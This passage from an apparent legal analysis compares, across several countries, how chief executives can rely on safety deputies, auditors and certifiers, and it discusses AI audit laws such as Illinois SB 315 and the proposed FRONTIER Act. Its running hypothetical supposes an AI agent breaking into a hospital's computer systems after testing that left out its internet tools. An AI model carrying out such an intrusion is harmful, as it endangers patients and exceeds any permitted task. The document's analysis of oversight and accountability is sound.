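In the invented case, the hospital's strongest claim against the chief executive is participation, since the chief executive personally approved the release. The chief executive never saw the memo, which helps the defence, because a court would ask what a prudent person with the same information would have done. That person might still have asked which version the testers had examined. The chief safety officer, who read the memo, is easier to sue. *Park* does not apply, because no AI statute includes that doctrine. If one did, not having seen the memo would be a poor defence, since the chief executive could have refused the release without it. If the company ran the agent in Britain and the break-in endangered patients, prosecutors could consider the 1974 Act. They could hardly prove consent or connivance when the chief executive had not seen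 the memo, so their case would depend on neglect, and on whether someone in that job should have arranged to receive such warnings.

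## Handing safety to a deputy or a safety department

The hypothetical chief executive can answer that arranging for warnings to arrive was the chief safety officer's job. Lawyers call this a reliance defence, the argument that a person acted properly by trusting a report, an adviser or a colleague. Legal systems allow a chief executive to appoint someone else to do the work, but they differ on what the chief executive must do afterwards. In New Zealand a judge convicted a well-regarded chief executive who had not made sure that his safety system was working. In France a chief executive who gives a deputy enough power may no longer be criminally liable for the deputy's failures.

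### The duty to find out

Australia's model work safety law, which nearly every state and territory has adopted, gives a company and its officers separate duties. The company must keep people safe so far as is reasonably practicable. Each officer must exercise due diligence by taking active steps to know the risks and check that the controls work. New Zealand borrowed this duty for its Health and Safety at Work Act 2015, after explosions at the Pike River coal mine killed 29 men in 2010. New Zealand's previous law punished officers who had directed or gone along with their company's offence. A royal commission on the disaster thought this did too little to make company leaders maintain a safety system.

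The High Court of New Zealand's *Gibson v Maritime New Zealand* (2026) reproduces the officer's duty in section 44 of the Act. Due diligence includes taking reasonable steps to:

1. keep up to date with health and safety matters;
2. understand what the business does and the dangers involved;
3. make sure that the company has, and uses, suitable resources and processes to control the risks;
4. make sure that it has a way of receiving information about incidents and dangers, and responds in time;
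5. make sure that it has, and uses, processes for meeting its legal duties;
6. verify that all these resources and processes exist and that people use them.

An officer must do what a reasonable officer would do in the same job and the same kind of business, so the head of a large port does not have to supervise the work the way the owner of a small fishing boat might. Under section 31, nobody can transfer a duty under the Act to another person.

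The definition of an officer covers directors and anyone else with significant influence over management, such as a chief executive, but not people who only advise them. A safety chief who can only make recommendations may therefore not have an officer's duty, even if everyone in the company regards safety as that person's responsibility.

### A death at the Port of Auckland

In the early hours of 30 August 2020, Pala'amo Kalati, a stevedore, was securing containers on a ship at the Port of Auckland. His foreman had let him and a colleague work beside an area where a crane was unloading, although the port's rules required everyone to stay at least three container widths (about 7.3 metres) from an operating crane. The crane lifted two containers with a third still attached at one corner, and the third came loose and killed Kalati. The port company pleaded guilty to two charges and was fined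 NZ$500,000, according to Lloyd's List. The maritime regulator also prosecuted the chief executive, Tony Gibson.

Gibson had delegated much of the safety work. The company had about 650 employees and a safety team of ten, whose manager reported to Gibson's deputy. It also had outside auditors, a database of safety observations, coaches who trained the stevedores, and supervisors who checked the work on every shift. Gibson never limited spending on safety, and he personally ran about 30 staff workshops a year. When he saw stevedores handling locks under hanging containers, he started a search for safer equipment, and a coach called the result one of the best things the port ever did for safety. Even the prosecution's main expert thought Gibson was the type to turn up at the terminal at 2 a.m. if he suspected a problem.

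Gibson had no reliable way to find out whether the stevedores followed the rule about cranes. In Auckland District Court's *Maritime New Zealand v Gibson* (2024), Judge Bonnar found that workers on the night shift often ignored it, that the training material described it inconsistently, and that the port's checks did not reveal the problem. Gibson did not know about the problem, but he had several reasons to look for it. A driver's death in 2018 had put him on notice that the company struggled to monitor what its workers did. In March 2019 the board received a report acknowledging that its table of incidents was probably incomplete because staff underreported them. A manager twice proposed putting a team leader in charge of each crew, and the company refused both times. The first proposal never reached Gibson, but the judge concluded that he must have known about the second.

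Judge Bonnar convicted Gibson of failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the port had a clear and working exclusion zone around its cranes, and to verify that it did. The judge acquitted him over a change in staffing during the pandemic. Gibson was fined NZ$130,000, out of a maximum of NZ$300,000, and had to pay NZ$60,000 towards the cost of the prosecution. He was the first officer of a large New Zealand company to be convicted of breaching this duty, according to Maritime NZ's *Health and safety obligations highlighted in sentencing of former port chief executive* (2025). The High Court upheld both the conviction and the sentence on appeal, according to Maritime NZ's *High Court dismisses Tony Gibson appeal* (2026).

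Gibson's lawyers argued on appeal that the trial had made him a proxy for the company, and that he was entitled to rely on his experts. Justice Gault accepted much of this as a statement of the law. An officer is not liable merely because the company failed, does not have to know every detail of the work, and may rely on subordinates where that is reasonable. Gibson could trust expert advice that three container widths was a safe distance, but he could not assume that workers kept that distance, because nobody had given him good grounds for believing it. The distinction resembles the one in Robert Boyle's tax case, between advice that needs an expert and a fact that anyone can ask about. Gibson, however, also had to make sure someone was collecting that information.

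Gibson also argued that the board had ultimate oversight of safety. This argument failed because every officer owes the duty separately. Prosecutors could have charged other people at the port, but their decision not to had no bearing on whether Gibson had met his own duty.

The prosecution's case had weaknesses. None of Gibson's ten direct subordinates gave evidence. The regulator never obtained the records in the safety database and had no evidence of what the heads of other New Zealand ports were doing. Its main expert worked from documents. Gault thought Judge Bonnar had been too quick to discount evidence of common practice and that the regulator had overstated its criticism of Gibson. He still upheld the conviction, because common practice can itself fall short of what is reasonable. This is a demanding standard for a conscientious chief executive, although the case concerned one of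 only seven risks that the company classed as critical.

New Zealand courts call this a strict liability offence because prosecutors need not prove that the officer intended the breach or knowingly took a risk. They must still prove that a reasonable officer would have done more, so in practice the standard is negligence. This protects careful officers better than a literal reading of *Park* would.

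Two Australian officers have successfully argued that they were right to trust their deputies. In *SafeWork NSW v Doble* (2024), the District Court of New South Wales acquitted a director who had relied on his chief safety adviser. In *Guilfoyle v Walshaw* (2024), a Queensland magistrate acquitted a managing director who had relied on an operations manager. The New Zealand regulator told the High Court that both decisions were wrong, but Gault saw no conflict between the acquittals and Gibson's conviction, since each case depended on its own facts.

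Gibson's lawyers also complained that Judge Bonnar had held his hands-on style against him. Gault agreed that it would defeat the purpose of the Act if a chief executive could avoid responsibility by staying remote while a more involved one faced a higher standard. The duty to find out largely prevents this, because a remote chief executive has usually failed to find out. New Zealand may still change the duty through a Health and Safety at Work Amendment Bill, which would alter how the law separates a director's due diligence from management, according to NBR's *Gibson conviction confirms who's responsible for health & safety*.

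### Banks and airlines

The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, applies a similar idea to finance. After the 2008 banking crisis, members of Parliament complained that top bankers could plead ignorance or hide behind collective decisions. Each senior manager now has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can take action against the manager for not taking the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Parliament planned to make managers prove that they had taken those steps but dropped the plan before the rule took effect, so the regulator has to prove that they did not.

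The Financial Conduct Authority's conduct rules let senior managers delegate if they choose a suitable person and oversee the work effectively. According to its guidance, they need reasonable grounds for thinking that the delegate has the capacity, knowledge and seniority for the job. They must then obtain progress reports and question what is in them. If a problem drags on, they may have to put more people on it, give it to someone else or deal with it themselves. The guidance states that a senior manager can delegate a task but not responsibility for it.

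Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer of the bank TSB, broke these rules by trusting a supplier. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform built by its sister company SABIS, and many could not get into their accounts. SABIS had confirmed in writing that it was ready, but much of that confirmation was based on what its own suppliers expected to achieve. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca £81,620 for not making sure that TSB got enough assurance about SABIS's readiness. The bank had already paid fines of more than £48 million.

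Aviation rules settle who is responsible for safety before an accident happens by making airlines name an accountable executive. This is a clear example of an accountable officer, a named person whom a law or regulator holds answerable for an organisation's safety. Under US federal aviation rules, the accountable executive must have final authority over the airline's operations, control the money and staff those operations need, and keep ultimate responsibility for their safety. The airline must also appoint managers who run the safety system day to day and report to the accountable executive. A safety director who does not control the budget therefore cannot be the accountable executive.

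Naming an accountable executive mainly prevents arguments about who had the final say, which the hospital's lawyers would otherwise have to settle from minutes and messages. It doesn't make that person automatically liable for a crash.

### Delaware's lower bar

Many large American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit business, are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs what their directors and officers owe the company. In *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting problems to them. Under later decisions, they are liable if they made no real attempt to set up such a system, or if they had one and consciously ignored its reports, but not if they were merely careless.

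*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is the leading example of a board with no system for monitoring safety. Three people died after eating contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. Managers had received worrying test results, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety, and no rule that managers must report such warnings to it. The company answered that it followed food safety regulations and that its managers dealt with the issue. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case continue because the board itself had to try to monitor the central danger of a business that made only ice cream. A break-in by an agent would be a similarly central danger for a company that sells AI agents.

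*McDonald's* (2023) extended the duty of oversight to officers. Shareholders accused the company's head of human resources, David Fairhurst, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. Vice Chancellor Laster held that officers must gather information about their own areas, which for a chief executive means the whole company, and report serious warnings upwards. Fairhurst never faced trial because the shareholders could not show that the board was unfit to decide whether to sue him.

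These duties are weaker than New Zealand's. A claimant has to prove bad faith, and Delaware's company statute protects directors who rely in good faith on officers or on experts chosen with reasonable care. Any money recovered goes to the company, so the hospital could not use these cases to collect its $200 million. Shareholders might use them to make the chief safety officer repay the company's losses if that officer had deliberately withheld the memo.

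### Two regulators write about AI

In April 2026 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, wrote to the firms it regulates about AI. APRA (2026) had examined a group of large firms in late 2025 and found boards that relied too much on suppliers' presentations and summaries. Many firms also relied on one-time checks, which suit AI badly because a model's behaviour can later change or deteriorate. APRA expects each firm to make someone responsible for every stage of an AI system's life, from design to retirement, and to monitor the system continuously. It did not add new requirements at this stage, but it will enforce the existing ones.

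The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which regulates companies and markets, followed in May with a letter about cyberattacks that use frontier AI. ASIC (2026) wrote, "Governance should not rely only on assurances." It said directors and executives should have evidence, such as test results, audit findings and lessons from past incidents, and reports on whether the controls work rather than on how much activity has taken place. After nine roundtables in June and July with more than 600 people from the financial sector, ASIC (2026) added that boards should decide before a crisis who has authority to escalate a problem, because AI leaves less time to respond.

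The letters are about firms that use AI or face attacks that use it, so they place no obligations on the hypothetical developer. But they show what two regulators consider reasonable reliance. By their standard, a two-week test of a version without internet tools is a check at a single point in time, and a report that the test took place is a report on activity.

*The AI Accountability Gap* (Lau and Tan, 2026), by two Australian lawyers, describes a typical bank in which the heads of technology, data, risk, legal and compliance each handle part of the AI risk and nobody owns all of it. It recommends a single owner with a written mandate. It also recommends that the board get some of its information through routes that bypass the people it oversees. If warnings can reach the board only through a chief safety officer, the company has an owner for safety but lacks that second safeguard.

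### France and Italy

French law allows criminal liability to move from the head of a business to a deputy. Prosecutors normally charge the head over breaches of workplace safety rules. In a group of judgments in 1993, the criminal chamber of the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, confirmed a general exception. Unless a statute forbids it, the head avoids criminal liability by proving that they delegated powers to someone with the necessary competence, authority and means. The exception does not apply if the head personally took part in the offence.

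French courts look at what the deputy could actually do. A site manager who needs permission to buy guard rails or stop the work does not have the means or the authority, whatever the contract says. The delegation must also be specific. The head cannot delegate control of the whole business, or give two people the same powers over the same work. French law does not require a written document, but without one the head will find it hard to prove the delegation.

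The usual argument for the rule is that it puts the threat of punishment on the person close enough to the danger to prevent it, and encourages companies to give that person real power. The worry is that a chief executive could appoint someone just to take the punishment. The conditions limit this, because appointing someone without real power does not protect the chief executive. French courts also treat a deputy with delegated powers as the company's representative, so the company can be convicted of offences the deputy commits on its behalf. The delegation changes little for a victim seeking compensation.

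Italy's 2008 workplace safety code sets similar conditions and adds more formalities. The delegation must be in writing with a verifiable date, and the deputy must accept it in writing. The deputy needs suitable experience, full powers of organisation and control, and an independent budget. The employer must still supervise how the deputy does the job, and can satisfy this duty by adopting and properly running a system of checks.

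Assessing workplace risks and appointing the head of the service that advises on preventing them are the only two duties an Italian employer cannot delegate. The employer may hire experts to help write the assessment but remains responsible for it. These limits make sense because a deputy can manage only the risks the company has recognised, and an employer who did not choose the main adviser could blame whoever did. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to the risk assessment would be the decision that a model is safe enough to release.

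### South Korea's chief safety officers

South Korea has tested the issue more often than any other country in recent years. Its Serious Accidents Punishment Act, in force since January 2022, allows courts to imprison the people who run a business if their neglect of certain safety duties causes a worker's death. The Act applies to the person who represents the business and has overall charge of it, or someone with equivalent responsibility for safety. Many companies hoped the word "or" would make a chief safety officer liable instead of the chief executive.

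Investigators were sceptical of chief safety officers from the start. In early 2023 Asia Economy's *KCCI Proposes Step-by-Step Response Measures for Major Industrial Accidents* reported a business chamber's finding that investigators pursued the chief executive even where the company had a chief safety officer, and saw the appointment as an attempt to protect the chief executive. Prosecutors said they would look for whoever really decided on safety, according to Choi and Heo in *Prosecution's Consecutive CEO Indictments... Focus on Unconstitutionality Ruling*. For years that person was the chief executive. *중대재해처벌법상 ‘경영책임자등’의 범위에 관한 판례 분석* (2026), a study of all 53 lower-court rulings up to July 2025, found none that treated a chief safety officer as the responsible person.

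In December 2025, a court acquitted a chief executive under South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act because the chief safety officer was the responsible person. It was the first such ruling, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *중대재해처벌법 위반사건에서 대표이사가 아닌 안전보건최고책임자(CSO)를 경영책임자로 보아 대표이사에게 무죄를 선고한 첫 판결* (2026). A subcontractor's worker had died at a warehouse construction site in Icheon after being trapped between a lifting platform and a steel structure. The main contractor had moved all its safety work into a new department in 2022. The chief safety officer, who headed the department, sat on the board and had 30 years of experience in construction, while the chief executive had little. The safety officer also had the final say in practice on the two matters in the charge, checking the site safety manager's performance and vetting contractors. Shin & Kim expected the prosecutors to appeal.

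On 20 October 2026 the Supreme Court set out, for the first time, a test for when a chief safety officer counts as the responsible person. The case concerned a 2024 fire that killed 23 people at the lithium battery maker Aricell. As 최 reports in *대법원, '아리셀 참사' 박순관 대표 징역 4년 확정* (2026), the chief executive must have handed the officer equivalent authority over all safety work, and the officer must have the final say on staff, organisation and spending within an allotted budget. Judges should look at what happens in practice, including how often the chief executive gives instructions or signs things off. If the officer could not realistically decide alone, the chief executive remains responsible.

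Aricell's chief executive, Park Soon-kwan, claimed to have given all authority over the company to his son, who ran its operations. The trial judges did not believe him. According to Shin & Kim's *리튬 배터리 공장에서 발생한 화재로 23명이 사망하고 9명이 상해를 입은 대형 산업재해와*, the father dealt personally with loans, staffing and orders, read weekly reports, and sent instructions by phone and messaging app. The judges sentenced both men to 15 years in prison. An appeal court reduced this to four years for the father and seven for the son, and the Supreme Court upheld those sentences. Aricell also had written rules for assessing risk, but the justices gave it no credit for them because the rules did not deal specifically with lithium fires, and the company had made no assessments since 2023.

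Trusting an employee did not protect Kang Dong-seok, the former chief executive of the bakery company SPL, from a criminal conviction. A worker in her twenties died in a sauce mixer at one of the company's factories in 2022. Kang had a duty to check at least every six months that SPL was obeying safety law. He approved a poor compliance report simply because he trusted the employee responsible, without asking how the check was done, according to 김 (2026) in *‘끼임 사망사고’ 발생한 SPL, 2심서 벌금 20억…1심의 20배로 증액*. In June 2026 appeal judges doubled his suspended prison sentence to two years. They concluded that he at least suspected the report of full compliance was a formality, according to 안 (2026) in *노동자 끼임 사망, 현장 책임 무겁다”…1심 1억→2심 ‘역대 최고 20억’*.

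A case about a quarry collapse shows how the search for the real decision-maker can go wrong. Three workers died, and prosecutors charged the chairman of the whole business group under the 2022 Act because he received regular reports and sometimes gave instructions. In February 2026 the court acquitted him. Shin & Kim's *대표이사가 아닌 계열사 총괄회장은 특수한 경우가 아닌 이상, 중대재해처벌법상 경영책임자에 해당하지 않는다는* (2026) explains that the judge treated the quarry company's chief executive as the responsible person by default. But prosecutors had charged the chief executive only with other offences. The judge acquitted both the chief executive and the chief safety officer because the site manager had run safety at the quarry. Only the site manager was convicted.

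Labour groups fear that the Supreme Court's test will be used to justify light punishments, according to 최 (2026), in *‘23명 참사’ 아리셀 대표 징역 4년 확정… 유족 ‘울분’*. The test is stricter than that suggests, since few chief executives are willing to give up the final say over safety staff and spending. But it also has a perverse effect, because a chief executive who asks questions, signs things off and gives instructions creates evidence against the claim to have delegated, whereas in New Zealand asking those questions would be part of the defence.

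### What a valid handover requires

| System | Can a competent deputy free the chief executive? | What leaves the chief executive exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Australian and New Zealand work safety law | No, but trusting the deputy can be reasonable | Not checking that the controls work |
| UK banking rules | No, but trusting the deputy can be reasonable | Choosing the wrong person, or not questioning their reports |
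| US airline rules | No | Having final authority, which the named executive must have |
| Delaware company law | Usually | Having no reporting system, or knowingly ignoring warnings |
| France | Yes, from criminal liability | Taking part in the offence, or giving the deputy too little power |
| Italy | Partly | The risk assessment, one appointment, and poor supervision |
| South Korea | Yes, if the deputy has the final say on safety | Making the decision, or being the only person who could |

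Most of these legal systems require a deputy who is competent for the job and has the authority, money and staff to act on what they find. France, Italy and South Korea make these conditions for transferring liability to the deputy. In New Zealand and Britain, they help to show that trusting the deputy was reasonable. A safety chief who can only advise fails the authority requirement everywhere. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend a delay but not impose one, so it would fail that requirement if the company's chief executive tried to rely on it under French law.

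The legal systems also agree that a chief executive cannot blame a deputy for a decision the chief executive made. This matters more in AI than in construction, because the chief executive of an AI company often decides whether to release a model, while the chief executive of a building company rarely decides where to put a lifting platform. Even in France and South Korea, delegation protects chief executives only from liability for failures in work they have really left to someone else.

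The main disagreement is over how closely a chief executive should watch the deputy. Italy has the most sensible answer, because it separates supervising a deputy from overruling one, so an employer can check that the deputy is doing the job without taking it back. South Korean courts could reach the same result by counting only the times the chief executive made a safety decision, not the times they asked about one.

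### The memo that never arrived

In the invented case, the chief executive would struggle to use the delegation rules of France or South Korea, because the chief safety officer only gave advice and the chief executive made the decision. In Italy, judging the risk was never the deputy's job alone. New Zealand's law would apply if the company operated there and the break-in endangered patients. The chief executive could then argue that it was reasonable to trust an experienced chief safety officer. One lost memo doesn't prove that the company's system for receiving warnings was inadequate, but the prosecution's case would be much stronger if every warning had to pass through the chief safety officer and nobody checked what that officer left out. If staff could also write to the board, or if the chief executive had asked whether anyone objected to the release and been told that nobody did, most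 of the fault would lie with the chief safety officer. A chief executive who never asked that question would have a weak defence.

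## External audits as a defence

The chief executive in the invented case had more than the chief safety officer's word. An outside firm had tested the agent for two weeks, and its engineers had no careers to protect inside the company. This can be a better excuse than trusting a deputy, depending on what the firm examined and how much the chief executive knew about the examination.

### Three questions for an auditor

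An external audit is an examination by an outside body of whether a developer's controls exist, work or are sufficient. In practice an auditor may be trying to answer any of three questions:

- Compliance. Did the company follow its own rules? The auditor compares the company's records with its safety framework, checking for example that staff ran the promised tests and that the right person signed the release.
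- Controls. Do the safeguards work? The auditor might stage a break-in and see whether the monitoring software raises an alarm.
- Safety. Is the system safe enough to use? The auditor has to judge how much danger remains with every safeguard running, and whether anyone should accept it.

Passing a compliance audit does not show that an AI system is safe. Suppose a company's published framework lets staff test an agent without its internet tools. The company tests it that way, an auditor correctly confirms that the company followed the framework, and the agent still breaks into a hospital's computer systems. A compliance audit only checks a company against the standard it wrote for itself, so a company that wants clean audits has a reason to promise little.

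Good results on controls come closer, but they can also mislead. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn against "abstraction errors", which means drawing conclusions about a whole system after examining only one part. Risk also depends on the surrounding software, the hardware and how the company makes decisions. The two-week test is an example.

Safety is the hardest of the three to audit because somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, whereas a compliance auditor can look up the standard. If no legislature has set a safety standard, the auditor has to set one, which most auditors would rather not do.

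### When the law accepts reliance on an expert

Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees, board committees or carefully chosen experts. If the report comes from an outside expert, the directors must reasonably believe that its subject is within that expert's competence.

The protection covers only informed reports. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union approved a sale of the company after a 20-minute talk by its chief executive. They had no written analysis, and neither the chief executive nor the finance chief had worked out what the company was worth. The Delaware Supreme Court held that section 141(e) did not protect the directors, because the two executives had not studied the question and so their statements did not count as reports.

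The same court set out other ways to defeat the defence in *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a dispute over the roughly $140 million that Disney paid a departing president under a contract the board had approved with a pay consultant's help. Shareholders can show that the directors did not actually rely on the expert, that they chose the expert carelessly, or that the problem was so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert advised. The last is the most dangerous for an AI company, because noticing that a test left out the internet, like looking up the tax deadline in Robert Boyle's case, takes no special expertise.

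Section 141(e) has two limits that matter more to the hospital. It mentions only directors, so a chief executive who sits on the board can use it when voting as a director, but it does not clearly cover a release they approved as an officer. It also concerns directors' duties to the company and its shareholders. If a stranger sues for negligence, the outside test is only evidence that the defendant took care, and the jury decides how much weight it deserves.

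Australia's condition is more demanding. Section 189 of its Corporations Act presumes that directors' reliance on a professional adviser was reasonable only if they relied in good faith and after independently assessing the information, given what they knew about the company. The leading case on what directors have to notice for themselves concerns a shopping-centre owner's debts.

### The debts that the auditors missed

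Centro Properties Group owned and managed shopping centres in Australia and the United States. Its 2007 accounts listed about A$1.5 billion of debt as long-term although it was due within a year. They also left out guarantees of about US$1.75 billion that Centro had given for an associated company's short-term debts. PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), one of the world's largest accounting firms, audited the accounts and missed the errors. In December 2007 Centro announced that it was having trouble refinancing, and its shares lost about three-quarters of their value in a day.

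In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), ASIC, the companies regulator, sued seven directors and the chief financial officer. The directors argued that they had a qualified finance team, an audit committee and PwC, none of which had warned them of a problem. Justice Middleton of the Federal Court still found them all in breach of their duties, though he did not doubt their honesty or expect them to repeat the audit or master accounting standards.

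The directors had to read and understand the accounts, because Australian law requires directors themselves to approve them. Board papers had already shown them that large debts were falling due. Anyone who knew this and read the accounts carefully should have asked why so little debt was listed as short-term. Some directors complained about the volume of documents, and the judge replied that a board can control how much information it receives.

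Part-time directors could have caught this error even though trained accountants overlooked it, because it was a mismatch between two things the directors had in front of them and the sums were enormous. If the mistake had been in a technical valuation, one could fairly object that they were unlikely to catch what the accountants had missed.

The penalties were mild. The chief executive had to pay A$30,000, the chief financial officer was banned from managing companies for two years, and the non-executive directors received no penalty beyond the finding against them. PwC later contributed about A$67 million to a A$200 million settlement with investors. Investors could also sue the auditor, but its failure did not excuse the directors.

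### Why executives sign accounts that auditors have checked

The US Congress had to deal with failed audits too, after Enron and WorldCom collapsed in 2001 and 2002. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had approved both companies' accounts. WorldCom's chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, told his jury that he didn't know about finance and accounting. The jury convicted him, but only after a long trial to establish what he knew.

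The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 addresses the excuse that an outside auditor approved the accounts. Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must personally certify each annual and quarterly report, even though an auditor also examines the annual accounts. Auditors check samples and depend on managers to show them what matters, so only the managers can vouch that nothing important was held back.

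Besides the figures, the officers therefore certify that they are responsible for the company's controls, that they designed those controls so that important information reaches them, and that they recently evaluated whether the controls work. They also certify that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud involving managers. A chief executive who has signed this can still claim that a warning never arrived, but that claim casts doubt on the certificate.

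Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, officers certify that their company's accounts are accurate only as far as they know. The criminal penalties, up to 20 years in prison, apply to officers who knew that a report did not comply, so a false certification does not automatically lead to a conviction. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under the Act, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud. Recovering money is easier, because a federal appeals court held in *SEC v. Jensen* (2016) that when misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, its chief executive and finance chief may have to return bonuses even if someone else committed the misconduct.

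### A dam certified as stable

On 25 January 2019 a dam holding mining waste collapsed at Vale's iron ore mine near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. Brazilian rules required Vale to obtain regular declarations that the dam was stable. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, had signed two, in June and September 2018.

According to Brazilian prosecutors, TÜV SÜD's engineers had calculated a safety factor of 1.09 for the dam. At 1.0, the forces holding a dam together equal the forces pushing it apart, and experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. In a May 2018 email, one of the engineers predicted that the dam would fail the check and that Vale would corner the firm and ask whether it would sign. Prosecutors also allege that another firm refused to certify the dam and that Vale replaced it. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility for the collapse and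 maintains that its declarations met the standards in force at the time.

Vale's certificates did not protect it from paying. In 2021 it agreed to a R$37.7 billion settlement with the state of Minas Gerais, and in 2023 it paid $55.9 million to settle a US Securities and Exchange Commission case accusing it of misleading investors about the safety of its dams, partly through the stability declarations. A certificate that a company has reason to doubt can be worse than none, because showing it to others may be a separate wrong.

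State prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide in January 2020, 11 from Vale and five from TÜV SÜD, and charged both companies with environmental crimes. The case then moved to the federal courts, where prosecutors had to bring the charges again in 2023. In March 2024 an appeals court ended the case against Vale's former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, for lack of evidence, and prosecutors appealed to the Superior Court of Justice. Witness hearings for the other defendants began in February 2026 and are scheduled into 2027. After the hearings, a judge will decide whether a jury should hear the charges.

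Brazil's securities regulator also treated the two levels of management differently. In December 2024 it fined Gerd Peter Poppinga, who had run Vale's iron ore business, R$27 million for a lack of diligence, but it cleared Schvartsman, the chief executive, whose distance from the engineers has so far helped him.

Victims' families and the municipality of Brumadinho have sued TÜV SÜD's parent company in Munich, where the court held its first hearing in 2021. A certifier may owe something to the people living below the dam as well as to its client, Vale. If Vale's managers pushed for the signature, as alleged, the company could not have trusted the declarations in good faith. A company that can replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes is partly relying on its own judgment.

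### Illinois orders an annual audit

Illinois is the first US state to require frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed the requirement into law as SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first becomes large enough to qualify, whichever is later. The revenue threshold is the same as California's.

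Every year the auditor must examine whether the developer has met its obligations under the law and assess its internal controls for meeting them. The law requires developers to write and follow a safety framework, so the audit also covers whether they followed it. The report must describe whether the developer "substantially complied", explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. A developer that fails to have the audit done can face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

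Internal controls in this sense are the company's arrangements for obeying the law, such as who checks that staff have filed a report. They do not include the software that stops an agent from attacking a hospital, so a developer with weak software could still receive a clean audit. A hospital that was attacked could not sue under SB 315, because only the state attorney general can enforce it.

### The FRONTIER Act's two layers

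The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in July 2026, proposes a similar audit and a more ambitious one. Under the House text, every large frontier developer would have to hire an independent third party each year to check whether it complied with its own framework. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would also assess whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real power, which bears directly on whether a chief safety officer is more than an adviser.

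The second layer would apply only to "very large" developers, meaning companies that, with their affiliates, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Each would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess continuously whether its safeguards are adequate. Safety auditors usually lack a standard to apply, but the bill sets one by requiring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is an odd thing to ask an engineer to certify, because most of the benefits go to customers and shareholders, and there is no agreed method for weighing them against a small chance of mass death.

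The verifier would report to the government and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it would act on the recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether the plan is good enough. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have seven days to report it. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier would have 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model.

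The bill leaves a gap between a bad report and an emergency, because it penalises a developer for refusing access, failing to report or misleading the government, but not simply for rejecting a recommendation. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long campaigned for independent verification, welcomed the bill but asked for stronger tools to make companies fix weaknesses early.

| Examination | Compliance | Controls | Safety |
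|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Yes | Only the company's arrangements for obeying the law | No |
| FRONTIER Act annual audit | Yes | Only internal controls, including the power of senior safety staff | No |
| FRONTIER Act verification, for the largest developers | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only for catastrophic risk |
| Two-week test in the invented case | No | Partly, without internet tools | No |

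### Who pays when the verifier is wrong

The bill's non-delegation rule applies to the verifier. A verification organisation could hire specialists for part of an assessment, but it would remain "fully responsible" for the work and the report. The specialists would have to meet the same requirements on qualifications and conflicts of interest.

Another clause would leave a "fully responsible" verifier answerable mostly to the regulator. It would make a licensed verifier immune from lawsuits over losses caused by a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

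The immunity covers only catastrophic risk, which the bill defines with the same casualty and damage thresholds as SB 53, so the hospital's $200 million loss would not qualify unless enough patients were hurt. A careless verifier could therefore be sued over the hospital but not over a disaster ten times as expensive. The practical reason for the immunity is that few small firms could buy insurance against a catastrophe, so without some protection there might be no verifiers to license.

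Fathom argues that the government's power to revoke licences keeps verifiers accountable. The bill requires revocation when models that a verifier approved turn out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. Revocation threatens a verifier's future income, but it doesn't compensate anybody.

Suing a certifier can be hard even when it has no immunity. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a surveyor allowed a cracked ship to sail on after temporary repairs, and it sank within days. The cargo owners recovered only $500,000 from the shipowner and sued the surveyor's organisation for the remaining $5.7 million. The House of Lords held that the organisation owed them no duty of care. Three years later, in *Perrett v Collins*, the English Court of Appeal allowed an injured passenger to sue the inspector who had passed a home-built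 aircraft as fit to fly. Here too, a patient would have a better chance of succeeding against the certifier than the hospital would.

If victims can rarely collect damages from the certifier, the case for keeping the developer fully liable is stronger. The certifier's immunity is defensible on that condition, but not in a law that also protects the developer, because then the people harmed would have nobody to sue.

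### Does any of this give the developer a defence?

Nothing in the July text of the FRONTIER Act excuses a developer because it passed an audit or satisfied a verifier. The bill would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements on frontier developers, but it would leave general state law in place, including the negligence law the hospital would rely on. Levi and colleagues describe duties and penalties in Illinois but mention no protection for a developer with a clean audit. Other proposals would give verified developers a safe harbour from negligence lawsuits.

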